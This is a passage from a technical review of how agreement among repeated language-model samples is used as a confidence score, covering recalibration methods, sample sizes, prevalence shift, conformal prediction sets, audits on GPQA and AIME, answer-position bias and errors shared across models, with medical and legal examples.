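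Earlier work also suggests that the formula matters less than one might expect. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) took 40 samples per question on nine sets of reasoning problems. GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.119 with agreement, 0.116 with an entropy measure, and 0.114 with the gap between the two most common answers. Plain agreement worked best for most of the open models.

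The 20 runs took an average of 29 minutes of processing per case with GPT-5 and two minutes with GPT-4o. A hospital could start them all at the same time, since none depends on another. Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable results.

### Fitting the score to local cases

To recalibrate, a hospital collects past cases like those it will use the model on, with answers settled by biopsy or follow-up. It runs the model on them with the same prompt and number of samples as in daily use, then records each score and whether the model's answer was right. It should use consecutive cases, because the ones colleagues remember or teach from are unusual.

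*Histogram binning* is the simplest way to turn these records into probabilities. The hospital groups the cases by score and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its group. The table shows an example with 300 invented cases.

| Matching answers out of 20 | Cases | Right | Displayed probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 136 | 85% | 79–90% |
| 15 to 19 | 80 | 52 | 65% | 54–75% |
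| Fewer than 15 | 60 | 24 | 40% | 29–53% |

For a case with 20 matching answers, a radiologist would see "85%" instead of "100%". The drawback is that every case in a group gets the same figure, whether 15 or 19 of its answers match.

*Platt scaling* fits a smooth S-shaped curve instead:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

A program chooses the numbers a and b that make the recorded outcomes most likely. With a = 5.35 and b = −3.62, for example, an agreement score of 1.0 becomes 85%, 0.8 becomes 66% and 0.6 becomes 40%. Two numbers are easy to estimate from few cases, but the curve fits badly if the true relationship has a different shape.

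*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability, and it fits a step function to the data. If answers with a score of 0.80 were right 70% of the time and those with 0.85 only 60%, the program merges the two groups and gives both the combined rate. The step function can fit any rising pattern, but with few cases it also fits chance variation in the data.

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tried all three methods on eight open models that answered questions about medical images, again with 20 samples each. Before recalibration, every model was overconfident. The largest Qwen model had an average agreement of 95% but an accuracy of 65%. For a smaller Qwen model on free-text questions, recalibration reduced the agreement score's calibration error from 0.400 to between 0.094 and 0.104, depending on the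 method. The error measure is a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group. No method was consistently best, but all reduced the error much more than changes to the prompt did.

Byun and colleagues divided the questions into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using a fit made without the cases in that part. This is essential because histogram binning always looks perfectly calibrated on the cases used to fit it. In the invented example, the 85% was calculated from 136 right answers out of 160, so those same answers cannot show that 85% is correct.

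The hospital then has to check subgroups. Suppose the 160 cases with full agreement included 120 adults and 40 children, and the answer was right for 114 of the adults and 22 of the children. The displayed 85% is correct for the whole group, but the rate is 95% for adults and 55% for children. A paediatric radiologist who trusted the display would follow wrong advice in 45% of the cases with full agreement.

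If the model, prompt or patients change, the calibration has to be redone with new cases. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured the effect of reusing a calibration map instead, using token probabilities on mathematics problems. A Llama model's raw scores had an ECE of 0.17 on one set of school problems. When the researchers applied an isotonic map fitted to a Qwen model on the same problems, the ECE rose by 0.46. Applying a map fitted on hard problems to easy ones also made calibration worse, although the reverse improved it. Suppliers replace their models often, so a hospital needs a way to notice when the model behind its display has changed. Models trained to return a probability for each option need the same local checks.

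### How many cases are enough

Ma and colleagues found that about 50 labelled examples substantially reduced calibration error. That is enough to correct gross overconfidence, but a hospital needs far more cases to show that errors are rare.

Suppose the model gave 20 matching answers in 60 test cases and all 60 were right. Histogram binning would display 100%. But if the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 60 independent cases would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, which is 4.6%. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the solution of:

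(1 − error rate)^60 = 0.05

The hospital can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 4.9%, or about one wrong answer in 20.

The hospital needs 299 cases without an error to bring the bound down to 1%, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is just under 0.05. When there are no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. One error among the 299 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the hospital would then need about 470 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

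Only cases in the high-agreement group count towards these totals. In the invented hospital, 160 of 300 cases had full agreement, so the hospital would have to label about 560 cases to obtain 299 with full agreement. A separate 1% bound for children would require 299 high-agreement cases in children. The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of future patients.

The radiology study could not support such a claim for any of its models. Its 94 cases would be too few even if a model's answers had all agreed and been right in every case. Han and colleagues also divided the cases into ten groups, averaging about nine cases each, to calculate ECE, and they warn that the results may be unstable.

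Calibrating an accurate model takes more cases because the model makes few errors to learn from. Ma and colleagues saw this on their easier problems, where small random samples contained mostly confident right answers and gave little information about overconfidence. They suggest choosing calibration examples so that errors appear more often. A hospital that did this would have to correct for the extra errors afterwards, or the displayed probabilities would be too low.

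### When the disease becomes rarer

A map can also fail when *prevalence*, the share of patients who have the disease, differs between the data used to develop a system and the site that uses it. This difference is called a prevalence shift. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists the season and how developers select cases among the common causes.

Suppose a hospital fits its map from scores to probabilities on patients with a suspicious nodule, 30% of whom have cancer. A certain score then corresponds to a well-calibrated 80% chance of cancer. A clinic installs the same system, but only 10% of its patients with nodules have cancer.

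If we take 1,000 patients at each place and assume the score appears in 40% of those with cancer, the 80% figure determines how often it appears in those without cancer.

| | Hospital (30% prevalence) | Clinic (10% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 300 | 100 |
| ...who get this score | 120 | 40 |
| Patients without cancer | 700 | 900 |
| ...who get this score | 30 | 39 |
| Chance of cancer given this score | 120 ÷ 150 = 80% | 40 ÷ 79 = 51% |

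The 40% is arbitrary and does not affect the result. The calculation is shorter with odds, the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the clinic ÷ odds of disease at the hospital)

Here the corrected odds are 4 × (0.111 ÷ 0.429) = 1.04, or a probability of 51%. The clinic's display still shows 80%, though nearly half of the patients with that score do not have cancer.

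This correction is valid only if nothing else changes. The clinic may see smaller tumours that are harder to recognise, so fewer of its patients with cancer would get the high score. The true figure would then be below 51%, and it could be found only by using cases from the clinic.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that prevalence shifts worsen calibration and lead to poor decisions. It proposes estimating the local prevalence, recalibrating the scores and then resetting the threshold for action. The threshold needs resetting because a rule such as "biopsy above 70%" selects different patients once the probabilities change.

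Editors choose teaching quizzes to be instructive, so the mix of diagnoses is probably very different from that in an ultrasound department. One of the five options is also always correct, while a real patient's diagnosis may not be among those listed. The scores from the 94 Korean cases can show which signals are worth testing, but hospitals should not use them to set the probabilities shown on their screens.

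### Sets of answers with a coverage guarantee

A system can list several answers, with a guarantee that the right one is usually among them, instead of attaching a probability to one answer. *Conformal prediction* is a method for building such lists, called prediction sets. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed how to build them from repeated samples, and Testoni and Calixto used a similar procedure with 20 samples per question.

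Suppose a hospital wants sets that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time and has 99 past cases with known answers. For each case, it takes the share of samples that gave the right diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. If 17 of 20 samples were right, the result is 0.15. A high value means the model rarely gave the right diagnosis. The hospital sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold.

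If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis that appears in at least three of the 20 samples, and a longer set means more uncertainty. If the model answers "haemangioma" 12 times, "metastasis" five times, "abscess" twice and "cyst" once, the set contains haemangioma and metastasis.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's value among the 99 old ones. If the new patient resembles the past ones, that value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the right diagnosis is in the set. This requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. A prevalence shift breaks this condition. The model does not have to be accurate or well calibrated, though a poor model produces long sets.

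Those sets become useless if the right diagnosis is missing from all 20 samples in more than a tenth of past cases, because the threshold then rises to 1 and every set includes every option. GPT-4o would probably have this problem on the Korean quizzes, since its answers agreed closely and many were wrong. In free text there is no list of options to fall back on, so sets made only from sampled answers could not reach 90% coverage.

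Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over patients. If 80% of cases are easy and their sets contain the right answer 97.5% of the time, overall coverage can be 90% even though sets for the hard cases contain it only 60% of the time. A physician looking at a hard case would still see a set labeled 90%. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual case from a limited number of examples without strong assumptions. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports the same weakness in hospital records, where sets that met the intended coverage overall fell short of it for several clinically important groups.

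Conformal methods may give the sickest patients too little coverage. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers, for which the conformal method produces a range of values instead of a list. A standard conformal method gave high-risk groups too little coverage in 57 of the 68 combinations they checked. In one of the two groups of research volunteers, ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 83% for patients with more severe dementia.

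Calibrating each group separately does not always help. For volunteers with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, 90% ranges contained the true value 87% of the time when Zhong and colleagues calibrated on everyone, but only 56% of the time when they calibrated on that group alone, because the group was too small. With n calibration patients, coverage cannot exceed n ÷ (n + 1) unless the range is infinitely wide, so four patients give at most 80%. They also found groups whose outcomes were harder to predict, where calibrating on more patients from the whole population would not close the coverage gap. Their combined remedy raised coverage for the gene-variant group to 91%, but its ranges were about 60% wider than those calibrated on everyone.

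The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. A hospital usually calibrates only once, so its coverage may fall below the target. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeated the calibration many times on images of colon tissue, with a target coverage of 90%. When each calibration set had ten images, 19% of the sets led to coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared with 200 images per set.

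### Answers that share a score

Recalibration corrects the average for each score level. In the invented hospital, 24 of the 160 answers with full agreement were wrong, so after recalibration all 160 are shown with an 85% probability of being correct. That figure is accurate for the group, but a radiologist still cannot tell which 24 answers are wrong.

Measurements by Byun and colleagues show this limit. For the Qwen model whose calibration error fell from 0.400 to about 0.1, the AUROC of the agreement score on free-text questions was 0.643 both before and after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression left it at 0.642, and histogram binning lowered it to 0.628 by giving the same figure to answers whose scores had differed.

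*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) reports the same gap between calibration and ranking. A small model checked its own reasoning on 250 medical questions, which were chosen because several versions of the model had disagreed about them. The check halved the ECE, from 0.355 to 0.178, but the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.574 to 0.556. Combining four versions of the model lowered the ECE to 0.091, but the AUROC reached only 0.630. Average confidence was then 57%, close to the accuracy of 59%, but the confidence scores gave little help in judging any single question.

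Separating answers that share a score requires information beyond that score. The Top Weighted Score adds a little information, since two cases with 20 matching answers can differ in stated confidence. Byun and colleagues added a stronger signal by altering each image slightly, in ways that should not affect the diagnosis, and comparing the model's answers before and after. A large change suggested that the answer was not based on what the image showed. Combining this signal with agreement raised the Qwen model's AUROC on free-text questions from 0.643 to 0.750. The gains on yes-or-no and other closed questions were inconsistent, and the extra check required another 20 runs per case.

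## An audit of agreement on hard science questions

In the invented hospital, 15% of the answers with full agreement were wrong. On very hard questions, the share can be much higher. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited the agreement scores of three OpenAI models from 2025. When at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed on a science question, the answer was wrong 48% of the time.

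The data came from a graduate computer science course. Its 53 participants ran GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano 50 times on each question they were assigned. The questions came from two sets. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. The other set has 196 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The participants submitted 5,300 batches of 50 samples, or 265,000 samples in total.

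Each participant compared two conditions on the same questions: nano with mini, mini with GPT-4.1, or mini with and without a request to write out its reasoning. They all sampled at a temperature of 1 but wrote their own prompts. Ding then checked whether the most common answer in each batch was right.

### How closely agreement followed correctness

Ding measured the link with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when answers with higher agreement scores are no more or less likely to be right. Because each answer is either right or wrong, even a perfect ranking cannot reach 1, and the maximum is about 0.87 if half the answers are right. All twelve correlations in the audit were positive, from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows four of the six conditions, with mini's first row taken from the comparison with GPT-4.1.

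| Model | GPQA accuracy | GPQA mean agreement | GPQA correlation | AIME correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, written reasoning | 58% | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Agreement was more informative on AIME, probably because a model that is guessing can spread its answers over a thousand numbers. On questions with four options, even random guesses agree about a quarter of the time.

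GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA but the lowest correlation on both sets, and it was no more accurate than mini. Most of its agreement scores were close to 1, so they varied too little to rank its answers well. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and found an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, compared with 0.68 for mini.

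Other confidence signals were not clearly better than agreement. On 50 GPQA questions with mini, the correlation was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to its own answer being true. With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance.

### What an 80% threshold would have let through

Suppose a system accepts every answer with at least 80% agreement and withholds the rest. The table applies this rule to 100 GPQA questions, using the rates Ding reports.

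| Model | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Error rate among accepted | Error rate with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50 | 25 | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62 | 22 | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, written reasoning | 59 | 17 | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77 | 37 | 48% | 52% |

With GPT-4.1, the rule withholds 23 answers, about eight of them right, and lowers the error rate by only four percentage points. Mini and GPT-4.1 would each pass about 40 right answers to the user, but GPT-4.1 would also pass 37 wrong ones, compared with 22 for mini. A buyer who assumed that higher agreement meant a better model would have chosen GPT-4.1, the worse of the two.

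A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that all 50 samples agreed in about half of GPT-4.1's batches on GPQA, but the unanimous answer was right only 59% of the time. Mini's unanimous answers were right 74% of the time, or 83% with written reasoning.

Smaller models can do even worse. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples per GPQA question from two older open models with seven and eight billion parameters. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen2.5-7B was right 52.5% of the time and Llama-3-8B 28.6%. Llama was more accurate on the questions where its samples agreed least, so using a threshold to keep only its high-agreement answers would have kept some of its worst ones. Bahuguna could not explain this.

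None of these error rates should be applied to routine medical or legal work, because GPQA questions are meant to be hard for experts and the course runs also seem to have understated what the models could do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports GPQA Diamond scores of 66.3% for GPT-4.1, 65.0% for mini and 50.3% for nano, 10 to 18 points above the course results. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* quotes an independent evaluation that agrees with OpenAI's figures for the two larger models. The participants' prompts probably explain part of the gap. GPT-4.1 was never asked to write out its reasoning, and Ding marked answers wrong when the software could not read them.

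The audited models are also old. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the best models scored about 95% by September 2026. A model that accurate gets only about five in 100 questions wrong, so it could be wrong on nearly half of its high-agreement answers only if it had very few of them. But some professional questions may be as hard for a current model as GPQA was for GPT-4.1, and users cannot tell from a high agreement score when that is the case.

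Another weakness is that the participants did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore reran mini and GPT-4.1 in fixed versions, with 20 samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Both got 48% right, but GPT-4.1 again had higher mean agreement, at 0.89 compared with 0.82. The rerun was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement scores were also worse at ranking answers.

### The effect of written reasoning

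Having mini reason in writing before it answered raised the accuracy of its single samples on GPQA by 6.7 percentage points. The majority answer was right in 58% of batches with written reasoning and 52% without it, although the confidence interval for that gain just includes zero.

Written reasoning hardly changed agreement, which averaged 0.79 with it and 0.80 without, and 59% of the batches passed the 80% threshold in both conditions. But with written reasoning, the answers that passed were wrong 28% of the time instead of 39%, and the ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.22. The agreement score overstated accuracy by less, mainly because accuracy rose.

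It is less clear that reasoning helped the score rank answers. The correlation on GPQA rose from 0.26 to 0.38, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.27, and the correlation on AIME barely changed. The audit did not cover models trained to reason at length, whose samples may agree for other reasons.

### Effects of wording and answer position

An agreement score from a single prompt does not measure how the answer would change if a colleague phrased the question differently. Zhang, Tang and colleagues paired batches of mini's answers to the same GPQA question, mostly from different people's prompts. The majority answer differed in 40% of the pairs. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one batch agreed, the other batch had a different majority answer 17% of the time. Some of this disagreement is ordinary sampling variation, and the batches may also have differed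 in unrecorded ways.

Other errors persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong (at least 80% agreement, with no more than 30% of samples correct) for every participant who ran it. On two questions where the correct answer was B, every participant's models chose C.

Part of this repetition may come from the order of the options. All 50 samples in a batch use the same list, so if a model tends to favour or avoid a particular letter, that bias affects every sample in the same way and looks like agreement. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter. Mini and GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

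| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original order | 50% | 46% |
| Accuracy, shuffled | 29% | 39% |
| Questions whose majority answer kept the same content | 35% | 56% |
| Share of majority answers that were "D" | about 16% | about 15% |

If a model chose its answers by content alone, reordering the options would change the letter of its majority answer but not the content. The content of Mini's majority answer changed on nearly two-thirds of the questions. Both models also chose D much less often than the expected 25%, whichever option was there. Ding concludes that a meaningful share of the agreement on GPQA comes from the position of the options.

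The fall in accuracy is harder to explain. In the original order, the right answers were spread evenly over the letters, so avoiding D should have lowered accuracy about as much before shuffling as after. With 48 questions, the fall may be partly due to chance.

Position effects also differ between systems. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions from research papers chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected. Its developers now ask each question three times, with the options in the original order, reversed and rotated, and take the majority answer. This raised accuracy on their development questions from 85.4% to 90.2%, though the gain came from only two corrected answers. *SCOPE* (2025) reviews earlier research on the problem, including one study in which just shuffling the options brought leading models close to random guessing.

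*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that the source file for GPQA Diamond always lists the correct answer first. Running the test without shuffling the answers therefore rewards a model that tends to pick the first option.

A hospital or law firm can reduce the effect by shuffling the options between samples, as Testoni and Calixto did with their medical questions. A model that tends to pick one letter will then give different answers, which lowers the agreement score. Shuffling helps wherever the model chooses from a list, such as triage levels or billing codes, but not with free-text questions, which have no options to shuffle.

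### Errors that different models share

If one model's samples can share a mistake, a user might instead ask a second company's model and trust the answer when both agree. Ding explored this with three Claude models from Anthropic, taking ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions.

At first, the Claude models showed a pattern like that of the GPT-4.1 family. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, had the highest agreement. It reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. At or above the same threshold, the error rate was 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus was right on 58% of the questions and Sonnet on 63%, a difference of about two questions. These results are weak grounds for ranking the models. The benchmark tracker CodeSOTA lists Sonnet at 89.9% on GPQA Diamond, so the test conditions probably held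 the models back, and Ding could not control the sampling temperature.

Ding then compared the Claude models with GPT-4.1 on 46 questions that both families had answered. The table covers only questions that both models got wrong. The chance rate is how often the two models would match by luck if each kept its own mix of wrong letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Chance rate |
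|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The result for Opus could be chance, and all three results rest on very few questions. But a much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found the same thing. It used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

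Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. Buying models from two leading suppliers therefore gives less protection against errors than it seems to. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the scores were too high for models less accurate than that one, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

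Models share errors on forecasts as well as on examination questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Among human forecasters, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

How much a second model helps depends on its accuracy as well as on how its errors are correlated with the first model's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

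both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 25% of false claims. If their errors were independent, the share that both accept would be 6%. With a correlation of 0.36, that share is 13%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 only lowers it to 11%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts 20% of false claims, the share that both accept falls to just under 10%.

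Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average correlations among 15 open models, for pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A firm choosing a second model should therefore consider its error rate on the firm's own questions before considering its supplier.

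Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer on one test question, and 36 did on six others, and attributes the agreement to flaws in the test. Ding also found GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled. All four models in the comparison missed the same six of the 46 questions, and on one of these they all chose D where the key listed B. But mistakes in the key cannot explain most of GPT-4.1's errors. Newer models match the GPQA key on about 95% of the questions, so unless they learned the answers in training, few of the key's answers can be wrong.

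### Saving samples

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a program that stops once the answers have reached a consensus. It needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and the majority answer was wrong just as often. For mini with written reasoning, it needed 82% fewer samples.

Bahuguna tested a similar rule that takes eight samples, stops if at least six agree, and otherwise uses all 64. For the Qwen model, this took an average of 40 samples per question and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 36.8% compared with 36.9%. The rule works because early agreement predicts the result of the full vote, so it stops early on wrong answers as readily as on right ones.

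Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. Ding simulated a system that answered with a cheaper model when agreement was high and passed the other questions to a more expensive one. At best, it got 36% right, compared with 34% when questions were passed on at random and 40% when mini answered everything. The low-agreement questions went to GPT-4.1, which was less accurate than mini in these runs. A hospital that sends its low-agreement cases to a larger model should first check that the larger model does better on them.

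## Why repeated samples share the same errors

Every sample behind an agreement score comes from the same model and the same prompt. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but if its most frequent answer is wrong, the extra samples cannot show that.

### What five matching answers are worth

Suppose a legal research tool answers yes-or-no questions about whether claims are out of time, and samples its model's answer five times per question. On 70% of the questions, the model has learned the correct rule and is always right. On 15%, it has learned a false rule and is always wrong. On the remaining 15%, it has learned nothing useful, and each answer is a coin toss.

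The model's average accuracy is 70% plus half of 15%, or 77.5%. A supplier who knows only that figure might treat the five samples as independent, each with a 77.5% chance of being right. All five would then be right with a probability of 0.775⁵, or 28.0%, and all five wrong with a probability of 0.225⁵, or 0.06%. On this calculation, a unanimous answer would be right 99.8% of the time.

The table shows what would really happen with 3,200 questions.

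| Type of question | Questions | All five right | All five wrong | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 2,240 | 2,240 | 0 | 0 |
| False rule | 480 | 0 | 480 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 480 | 15 | 15 | 450 |
| Total | 3,200 | 2,255 | 495 | 450 |

The samples agree on 2,750 questions, and 2,255 (82%) of those answers are right. Nearly all the unanimous errors come from the false rule, so more samples would not remove them. With 50 samples, the coin-toss questions would almost never produce a unanimous answer, but the accuracy of unanimous answers would still be 82% (2,240 of the remaining 2,720).

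Disagreement between samples is still useful here, because the tool could send the 450 questions with split votes, where its answer is no better than a coin toss, to a lawyer. The supplier could also have noticed the mistake without knowing any right answers, because the samples were unanimous on 86% of the questions, and independent samples would have been unanimous on only 28%.

### Effective sample size

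The *effective sample size* is the number of independent samples that would estimate the model's average accuracy equally well. To derive it, give each sample a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If s is the average accuracy, the variance of one score is s(1 − s). Let r be the correlation between the scores of two samples on the same question, which is also the correlation between their errors. Adding up K scores adds K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, each equal to r × s(1 − s), so:

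variance of the total = K × s(1 − s) × (1 + (K − 1)r)

Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average score. For n independent samples that variance would be s(1 − s) ÷ n, and the two are equal when:

n = K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)r)

In the example, two samples are both right on 73.75% of the questions (the 70%, plus a quarter of the 15%). Independent samples would both be right on 0.775², or 60.06%. The difference, 0.1369, is the covariance. Dividing it by s(1 − s), which is 0.1744, gives the correlation, r = 0.785. Five samples are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and 50 are equivalent to about 1.27, which is close to the limit of 1 ÷ r for any number of samples.

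Survey statisticians use the same formula because people in one household tend to give similar answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to language models and attribute the correlation between samples to differences between questions. If one sample is right, the question is probably one the model can answer, so the next sample will probably be right too. The samples do not influence each other. When a small Llama model attempted the same problems in five separate sessions, its success rate on each problem hardly changed.

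Each new sample is another draw from the model's answers to the same question, so more samples give a better estimate of how often the answers agree. If the model answers "yes" half the time, the standard error of the share of "yes" answers falls from 22 percentage points with five samples to 7 with 50.

As samples are added, a majority vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a single sample has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five has 32%, and a majority of 51 has about 7%. Bay and Yearick saw this effect on 500 competition mathematics problems. With 256 samples per problem, a small Llama model produced the right answer at least once on 88% of the problems, but the majority vote was right on only 45%. The vote's accuracy barely changed after the first 64 samples.

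Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, measured the correlation in three open models on school mathematics problems. For each model, 32 samples were equivalent to between 1.7 and 2.1 independent ones. The table shows how often more than half of the 32 samples were right, and how often this would be expected if the samples were independent.

| Model | Predicted if independent | Observed |
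|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.6% | 42.4% |

Mistral's single answers were right less than half the time, so if they were independent, voting would make it much less accurate. When Yu and colleagues let the success rate vary between questions, their predictions came within 1.5 percentage points of the observed figures.

When a hospital has a second model check each answer repeatedly, the checks have the same weakness. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge whether an answer matched a reference answer, ten times per item. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical method that assumed independence underestimated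 the checkers' total error rate in all 42 settings they tested.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning affects repeated errors in Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. Both modes use the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a difference between them cannot come from model size or training data. Althoubi collected 74,944 samples by having each model answer 1,171 problems eight times in each mode tested. Half of the samples came from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and half from four other models.

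The measure is the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then:

collision index = sum over wrong answers of nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1))

Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, and four of those give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. The index is (4 × 3) ÷ (6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six gave the same answer and 0 if they all differed. Althoubi averaged the index over the problems with at least two wrong samples.

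| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

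Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. If it had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten rises would be about one in a thousand. The size of each rise is less certain, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero.

The index could rise because the reasoning mode makes fewer mistakes and its remaining errors come from harder problems. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Nine comparisons still had enough problems, and the index rose in all nine.

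Position bias is harder to rule out on the multiple-choice questions. Althoubi argues that it cannot explain the difference because the weights are the same with and without reasoning, but the written reasoning could change which letter the model tends to choose. The same rise also appears on the mathematics problems, which have no answer letters. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without.

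Overall, reasoning barely reduced the benefit of majority voting, even though it made wrong answers more likely to match, and matching errors are harder for a vote to discard than scattered ones. This is because reasoning also made errors rarer, and the spread of wrong answers affects the vote mainly when fewer than half of the samples are right. That happened on an average of 37% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one removed 32% of the smaller model's errors without reasoning and 31% with it.

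On the hard problems that remain, voting found the right answer less often when the models used reasoning. When only a minority of the smaller model's samples were right, the vote found the right answer 13% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. For the larger model, the figures were 20% and 15%. There were too few of these problems to be certain of the difference.

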